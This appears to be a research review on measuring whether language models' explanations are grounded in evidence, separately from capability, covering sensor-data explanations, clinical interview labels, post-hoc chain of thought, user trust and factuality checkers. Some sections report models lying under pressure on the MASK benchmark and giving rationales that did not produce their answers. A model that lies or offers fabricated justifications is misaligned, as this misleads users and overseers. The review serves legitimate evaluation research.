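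Two of the researchers independently scored the same 100 explanations to see whether people could apply the questions consistently. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and their scores differed by 0.091 on average. That difference is larger than the average difference between the two prompts in any of the three collections. Random disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient would still distort the scores. The published figures compare the two researchers with each other, not with Claude.

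### When more evidence helps

One might expect models to speculate less when they have more data. The table gives the open-prompt scores at the first, second and third levels of evidence.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.123, 0.117, 0.123 | 0.123, 0.023, 0.016 | 0.131, 0.123, 0.016 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.175, 0.175, 0.159 | 0.177, 0.143, 0.144 | 0.169, 0.151, 0.090 |
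| GPT-5-nano | 0.211, 0.208, 0.223 | 0.193, 0.213, 0.215 | 0.194, 0.207, 0.200 |
| Average | 0.170, 0.167, 0.168 | 0.164, 0.126, 0.125 | 0.165, 0.160, 0.102 |

More evidence lowered the average in GLOBEM and CollegeExperience but not in StudentLife. Llama accounts for most of both declines. GPT-5-nano's score was slightly higher at the third level than at the first in all three collections.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when the evidence is rich enough to suggest an explanation but not to establish it. At the third level, StudentLife includes the student's classes and assignment deadlines, whereas the other two collections have only general term dates and location. A deadline the next morning suggests that stress caused a bad night, but it doesn't show that the student was worried about the deadline, or even awake because of it. On this view, a nearly empty record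 is less risky because it gives a model less to build an explanation from.

The results support a more modest conclusion, that additional context doesn't reliably prevent overreach. StudentLife already had the highest average at the first level, by a small margin, and adding the deadlines didn't change that average. It stands out at the third level mainly because Llama's scores fell almost to zero in the other two collections. Llama may have become more careful there, or it may have just restated a longer block of data without explaining anything. The collections also differ in their students and sensors.

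A more direct test would add one suggestive detail to an otherwise identical record. In Madiraju's arithmetic experiment, which came close to this, models overlooked missing information more often when an invented detail gave them something to calculate with.

### Correct labels without enough evidence

Interviews about depression pose a similar problem, because patients often say something relevant to a symptom without making clear whether they have it. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether interview transcripts contain enough evidence for the symptom labels that models are supposed to predict. The labels come from clinical or self-report scores, which may reflect information missing from the transcript.

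A statement counts as evidence only if it is about the patient, refers to the right period, covers the symptom in question and the patient doesn't later withdraw it. A patient's remark that their mother can't sleep doesn't count. If the patient reports sleeping badly this week and then corrects this to last month, the report is no longer evidence about this week.

By these rules, 82.8% of 2,744 combinations of patient and symptom lacked sufficient evidence. The share depended heavily on the kind of interview. Evidence was sufficient for 74.1% of combinations in a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews but only 1.9% in a set of English interviews about distress.

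Xu and colleagues then had three small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-Plus, predict 87 of the labels. Each model got 52 right, including 42 that all three got right.

| Evidence in the interview | Labels that all three models got right |
|---|---|
| Sufficient, and supports the label | 8 |
| Partial or absent | 28 |
| Sufficient, but supports the opposite label | 6 |

Between 81% and 83% of each model's correct predictions in these interviews lacked support. This conditional unsupported rate was 15% to 23% for the leading models diagnosing faults in data pipelines. Some agents didn't look for the evidence available in the pipelines, whereas most of the interviews didn't contain enough evidence.

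Asking for a quotation first didn't help. Xu and colleagues told the models to find a decisive statement by the patient and check that it met the rules before predicting. Correct but unsupported answers made up 47% to 54% of all predictions with this step and 48% to 49% without it. A quotation can show readers the basis for an answer without adding any evidence missing from the interview.

Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient lowered the share to between 21% and 40%. But they then answered only 34% to 68% of the questions, and at least 69% of their remaining correct predictions lacked support.

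The standard is especially hard to meet when the correct answer is that a patient does not have a symptom, because the patient must rule out every part of it. In the final evidence ratings, no interview met the standard for a "no", so every correct "no" counted as unsupported. This raises the rates but doesn't explain the whole gap, since 76% of the combinations where the symptom was labeled as present also lacked sufficient evidence.

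Language models rated the evidence, but human ratings of 120 combinations gave a similar result. When Xu and colleagues used the human ratings to rescore the predictions that overlapped with this sample, the average unsupported share of correct answers was 79.1%, compared with 81.8% using the automatic ratings. The researchers ran each test only once and caution that the results do not show how the models reached their answers.

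### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A reader may take a rationale as an account of how the model arrived at its answer, but whether that account is accurate is a separate question from whether the evidence supports the rationale. A model could reach an answer for one reason and give a different, sound one, or it could accurately report a bad reason. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same distinction for medicine, where an explanation can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning didn't cause the answer.

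That review describes experiments in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) steered models' answers by adding biasing features to the prompt, and the models' explanations never mentioned those features. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes how leading models, without any planted bias, sometimes answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Both answers can't be right, so the reasoning offered for at least one must be faulty.

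In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for signs that five small models form an answer before their chain of thought. They asked the models yes-or-no questions on four subjects, recorded each model's internal activity just before its chain of thought began, and tried to predict the final answer from that activity. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions (0.5 is chance).

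| Task | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

An answer may be predictable because the question is easy, so Cox and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to push them towards the wrong answer. This often worked, and much more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. The written reasoning then tended to change to fit the new answer. In one case, a model that had reasoned correctly about a sports question stated after the change that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model gave true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

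Although these errors resemble the unsupported causes in the sensor study, the researchers induced them. The experiment shows that a model can invent support for an answer it has been pushed towards, but it does not measure how often this happens without a push.

The chain of thought also helps determine the answer on some questions. On logical deduction, where the final answer was hardest to predict in advance, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. In a further test on a model trained to reason at length, changing the model's internal activity rarely changed the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped models after each step of reasoning. Fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step, so the models had not generally settled on them at the start.

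A model is therefore more likely to write a rationale to fit its answer when it can answer the question without working anything out. None of these experiments tested open-ended explanations like those of the students' unusual days. A rationale written after the answer can still be well supported, just as a lawyer can write a sound argument for a conclusion chosen in advance.

### How readers respond

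Longer explanations can make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions, each with a model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old models.

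In one part of the study, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones. But the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their judgements was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, both close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

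One question in the study was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is their velocity. One of GPT-3.5's short explanations gave this answer but incorrectly said that velocity, rather than momentum, is conserved in collisions. A reader who doesn't know the physics could easily take the false reason as confirmation of the correct answer.

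Both the length and the wording of an explanation affected people's confidence in the answer. People were less confident when the explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Length doesn't always have this effect. In the experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither an answer's length nor its readability predicted how much people's confidence changed. But the personalised answers were only 21 words longer than the others, a much smaller difference than in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

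The kind of explanation may matter too. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science and mathematics problems that they mostly couldn't solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and people earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each person saw one of five kinds of supporting material.

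| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning text persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures are less clear-cut. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4, so it helped people somewhat to tell them apart. The full reasoning didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers at all. People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so even that 7-point difference could be due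 to chance.

People were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. DeepSeek-R1 had produced the full reasoning texts while working out its answers, whereas a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards. Yet people said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning texts.

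## How can grounding be measured separately from capability?

A correctness score can't measure grounding because it rises both when a model has learned more and when it guesses well. Take a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each. One model has learned 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, so its expected score is 40 + 15 = 55. A newer model has learned 80 and guesses the rest, so its expected score is 80 + 5 = 85. Both guess whenever they haven't learned the answer, and the 30-point gap reflects only how much they have learned. A third model has learned 50 answers and declines to answer the other questions. It scores 50, the lowest of the three, although it is the only one that makes no unsupported claims.

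Deducting a point for each wrong answer, similar to what Kalai and colleagues propose, would put the careful model ahead of the first one, 50 to 10. But the newer model would still lead with 70 because it knows so much, so separating grounding from capability takes a different kind of test.

### Scoring support as well as correctness

Researchers can grade an answer and its support separately when the test supplies the evidence, as Kwok and colleagues did for faults in data pipelines. Zhu and colleagues' 16 questions about overreach can be used even without a correct answer to compare against.

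Looking only at correct answers removes the most direct effect of capability, but the models may have solved different tasks. In the data pipelines, every unsupported correct answer from the seven main models was for a fault with a visible error. A stronger model that also solves many silent faults will have a lower unsupported rate overall, even if it takes just as many shortcuts on the visible ones. Comparing models only on tasks they all solved would correct for this, but would leave fewer tasks.

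This design also requires someone to decide in advance what evidence is sufficient. It records which evidence a model accessed, but the model's answer may not have depended on that evidence.

### Pairs that look the same to the model

A paired test avoids rewarding lucky guesses by giving each visible problem two versions with different hidden entries, as Bronder did with the tables of candidates. A model that answers without looking up the missing entry gives the same answer to both versions, which is right in one and wrong in the other. Researchers therefore give credit only when the model gets both right.

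Bronder also tested an automatic check on the 64 cases where the missing entry mattered. The model had looked up the entry on its own in 41 of them. For the 21 unsupported answers, 10 wrong and 11 right by accident, a program looked up the entry and gave the model another turn.

| 64 cases | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54 | 64 |
| Supported | 43 | 64 |

The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been right by luck, which now had support. The number of correct answers rose by 10 and the number of supported answers rose by 21, so measuring only correctness would have missed more than half of the improvement.

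The method works only where a program can list every possible value of the missing fact and calculate the answer for each, which is easy for a small table but very hard for a medical history. The method also needs control cases in which the evidence is already complete. In a larger experiment, Gemma 4 31B looked up the missing entry in all 512 of its first responses and made no unsupported claims. It may have done so because the entry affected the answer, or it may look things up whether or not it needs to. Results on complete tables could have distinguished these explanations, but Bronder had none for Gemma.

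### Taking the evidence away

Another approach is to remove the evidence for a claim and see whether the model still makes it. If it does, the evidence was not the reason for the claim. The size of the change gives a simple measure:

evidence effect = rate of making the claim with the evidence − rate without it

Suppose a researcher writes 100 reports about invented companies whose sales fell during a strike at a supplier. In one version of each report, an auditor's note establishes that the strike caused the fall. The other version replaces the note with a sentence of the same length about the next board meeting. The researcher asks two models why sales fell and counts how often each states as fact that the strike was the cause.

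| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the strike, with the note | 95% | 80% |
| Names the strike, without the note | 60% | 10% |
| Evidence effect | 35 points | 70 points |

If the strike was the cause in every case, Model A gets more answers right than Model B with the note and far more without it. But Model A names the strike in most reports that give no basis for doing so. Model B's answer depends much more on the evidence.

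A model that always names the strike and a model that never names it both have an evidence effect of zero. Some other scores can be high for a model that always gives the same answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test that asks models whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records it finds. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. That beat five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the same program 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

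The evidence effect alone can also mislead, so researchers should report the rates with and without evidence. A model that names the strike 35% of the time with the note and never without it has the same 35-point effect as Model A. The effect also depends partly on capability, because a weak model may misread the note. The rate without evidence measures unsupported claims more directly.

Using real companies would create another problem, because a model might know the cause from its training and have good reason to name it in both versions. The researcher must also remove every copy of the evidence, since a model may find the same information elsewhere, as the agent may have done when Kwok and colleagues hid objects from it. Changing one detail at a time, rather than several at once as Zhu and colleagues did, would show which detail prompted a claim.

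Bronder's larger experiment did the opposite and added evidence. Qwen3-32B gave 33 unsupported answers in 512 first responses. Bronder restarted each of those conversations from the point where the model had answered, then supplied one of three lookup results that differed by a single character.

| Lookup result | Model's response |
|---|---|
| Rules out the answer | Withdrew 33 of 33 answers |
| Confirms the answer | Kept 33 of 33 answers |
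| Gives no information | Withdrew 0 of 33 answers |

An extra turn was therefore not enough to make the model reconsider. Bronder tested only one version of one model on artificial tables, and only whether evidence could make it withdraw a claim, not adopt one. Of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported answer, 29 did so on only one of two attempts, so a test that runs each prompt once will miss many of them.

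### Comparing a score with capability

Researchers can also check statistically whether a test measures more than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safetywashing* for tests that developers use to measure safety. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results of each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer.

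Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, got worse as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined largely tracked capability.

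Their results for calibration show how much the choice of formula matters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = squared calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that are correct at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, while another is 90% confident and gets 90% right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model's score is better (lower) only because the model is more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with 0.20 for calibration error alone.

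A low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that a test measures grounding, since random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. A test with a high correlation may still measure grounding, because more capable models might really be better grounded.

To look for a difference beyond capability, a researcher can fit a line that predicts grounding from capability and see how far each model falls from it:

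remainder = grounding score − (*a* + *b* × capability score)

If *a* is 40 and *b* is 0.5, a model with a capability score of 60 should have a grounding score of 70. If it scores 78, its remainder is +8. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) uses the same calculation to compare models' science scores with the scores expected from their coding results. The remainder shows whether a model is better grounded than others of similar ability. A user choosing between two models should still look at the original grounding scores, because a gain that comes from capability is just as useful to them.

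The main weakness of this approach is the small number of models. Wang and colleagues compared agent-safety tests after adjusting for a capability score based on two tests of knowledge and scientific reasoning. Before the adjustment, two of the safety scores had seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The seven models in Kwok and colleagues' main comparison are therefore too few to settle whether grounding correlates with capability.

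Even a study of about 20 models can detect only strong relationships. Wang and colleagues estimated that theirs had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62 after adjusting for capability, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Models from the same company also tend to resemble one another, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of models. The study's capability score left out planning and tool use, so differences in those skills may remain after the adjustment.

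### Separating honesty from accuracy

MASK, a test of honesty, separates a model's behaviour from its knowledge by measuring both on the same question. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is made so that someone else will accept it. The model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one.

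One example concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test first gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as a press statement that would read better with a lower figure. It then asks for the rate three times in neutral terms, without that pressure. (Questions with a yes-or-no answer get two indirect questions as well.) Another language model extracts the figure from each response, and a program makes two comparisons:

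- accuracy compares the model's belief with the truth
- honesty compares its statement under pressure with its belief

If the true rate was 8%, a model that writes 8% despite believing it was 11.4% is accurate but dishonest, while one that believes and writes 9% is honest but inaccurate.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Of the ten models whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63%. Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

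The negative correlation may exaggerate the decline in honesty. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which a model lies, and a model counts as lying only where it has a consistent belief. Larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so they could be counted as lying on more examples. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs on 50% of the examples and lies on half of those. It lies on 25% of all the examples and scores 75%. A larger model that has consistent beliefs on 90% of the examples and lies on 40% of those scores 64%, although it lies less often when it has a belief. Other versions of the score gave somewhat weaker but still negative correlations, so the safer conclusion is that honesty did not improve with scale.

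Newer results also show large differences in honesty that size doesn't explain. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), most of the models compared scored around 45% for honesty on MASK, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. The report also gives a normalised score that leaves out examples where the model's belief is unclear, which deals with the problem above. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports a MASK-based experiment in which models of similar size and accuracy differed widely in honesty.

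*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it wrote raised its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 53.6% to 81.2%. Comparing the same model with and without this adjustment comes closer to holding capability fixed than comparing any two different models.

MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs, so it does not measure grounding. If a model doesn't know what the poverty rate was and makes up a figure, it has not lied by MASK's definition, but it has made an unsupported claim. A test of grounding can use the same design but compare each statement with what the evidence supports.

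### Controlling for length

A comparison of grounding also has to account for how much each model writes. Asking for the same number of words, as Zhao and colleagues did, helps, but one model can fit more claims into 100 words than another. Asking for an exact number of claims is better, provided that the evidence supports that many. A model told to list ten causes when the data support only two would have to invent the other eight to comply. Asking for "up to ten" avoids this problem.

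Checking ten random claims from each answer equalises the work of checking, but it doesn't make the answers equally difficult to write. The longer answer may still contain more obscure details, and the sample will include some of them.

Researchers should report the number of unsupported claims and their share of all claims. They should also report coverage, so that a model can't do well by writing almost nothing. Measuring coverage requires a list, prepared in advance, of the points that the evidence establishes and a good answer should include. In this invented example, the list has 20 points.

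| | Brief model | Fuller model | Nearly silent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 | 1 |
| Unsupported claims | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Unsupported share | 10% | 15% | 0% |
| Points covered | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Combined score | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which is low if either is low:

combined score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

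The nearly silent model has perfect precision but the lowest combined score. The fuller model has the highest, although it makes six times as many unsupported claims as the brief one, so the combined score is useful only alongside the figures used to calculate it. Because the score is a form of F1, it also gives no credit for declining a question that the evidence can't answer. The test therefore needs some questions of that kind, scored separately.

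### Checking claims automatically

Long answers contain too many claims for people to check them all, so researchers use programs that work in four steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title.
3. Retrieve text that might support the claim.
4. Have a language model judge whether the text supports it.

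Min and colleagues' FActScore skips the second step and, according to Zhao and colleagues, relies on a single Wikipedia page. A biography of Lanny Flaherty stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true and appears on the film's page, but not on Flaherty's, so FActScore marked it as unsupported. If the claim had mentioned only "the film", the judge could not have identified which film to check.

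SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites each claim, discards those it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and runs about five Google searches for each of the rest. BAFE, which Zhao and colleagues used for their results on length, rewrites only the claims that a Wikipedia page doesn't support and runs one Google search for each.

Zhao and colleagues compared the three programs with human judgements of 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each claim, and the majority decided. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

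| Program | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE did best with fewer searches, perhaps because a whole Wikipedia page gives more context than short search results. But its designers ran the comparison, and biographies suit a method that starts with Wikipedia.

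Agreement with people also makes a checker look better than it is when most claims are supported. If 90% of the claims in a text are supported, a program that approves every claim will agree with people 90% of the time. A useful evaluation reports both how often the checker rejects supported claims and how often it approves unsupported ones.

All three programs check claims against published sources. They can test whether a model kept to a supplied document only if the third step retrieves text from that document alone.

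### When checker error exceeds the difference

A checker's mistakes can hide a real difference between two models or create a false one. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *f* the share of supported claims that the checker wrongly rejects, and *m* the share of unsupported claims that it misses. Then:

measured rate = *u*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *u*)*f*

The table applies this to two hypothetical models. In the last row, the better model writes about more obscure subjects, so the checker wrongly rejects more of its supported claims.

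| | True rate (*u*) | Wrongly rejected (*f*) | Missed (*m*) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 5% | 10% | 10% | 14.0% |
| Worse model | 8% | 10% | 10% | 16.4% |
| Better model, obscure subjects | 5% | 13% | 10% | 16.9% |

If the checker has the same error rates for both models, it ranks them correctly, but the measured gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4. Most of the claims it rejects are actually supported. A 3-point difference between the models in one of these error rates is enough to reverse the ranking. Checking more claims doesn't help, because the checker repeats the same mistakes on the larger sample.

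If researchers know both error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate:

*u* = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

For the better model in the first row, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%. Estimating *f* as 8% instead of 10% would give 7.3%, almost the worse model's rate. To estimate an *f* of about 10% to within 2 percentage points, researchers would need to label roughly 860 supported claims by hand. Few published tests have nearly that many labels. MASK, for example, compared its automatic verdicts with the researchers' own labels on a sample of 150 examples, and 86.4% matched.

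Small gaps on a leaderboard can also come from chance alone. On MASK, GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples and GPT-4.5 Preview on 43.5%. With 1,500 examples, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, even before counting the judge's mistakes, so the ranking is very weak evidence of which model lies less often.

### A protocol

A researcher could combine these methods in a test of how well models keep to supplied evidence:

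1. Write about 400 short cases about invented people and organisations, each suggesting a plausible explanation. Keep some of them private so that developers can't train on them.
2. Make three versions of each case. In one, a decisive sentence establishes the explanation. In another, it rules the explanation out. In the last, a neutral sentence of the same length replaces it.
3. Give every model the same instructions, including whether it may use outside knowledge and a limit on the number of claims. Run each version several times, in separate conversations.
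4. Record how often each model asserts the explanation in each version. Report all three rates as well as the evidence effect. With 400 cases, the margin of error for one model's evidence effect is at most about 7 points.
5. Split the answers into claims and check them against the supplied text only. Report the number of unsupported claims, their share of all claims, and coverage of the points that the text establishes.
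6. Have people who don't know which model wrote each answer label several hundred claims per model. Use these labels to estimate the checker's two error rates for each model separately.
7. Include a program that always asserts the explanation and one that never does. If either beats a real model on the main score, change the score.
8. Measure capability with tests that contain no grounding score. Compare versions of the same model first, then look for a relationship across at least 20 models from many companies. Repeat that analysis with each company left out in turn.
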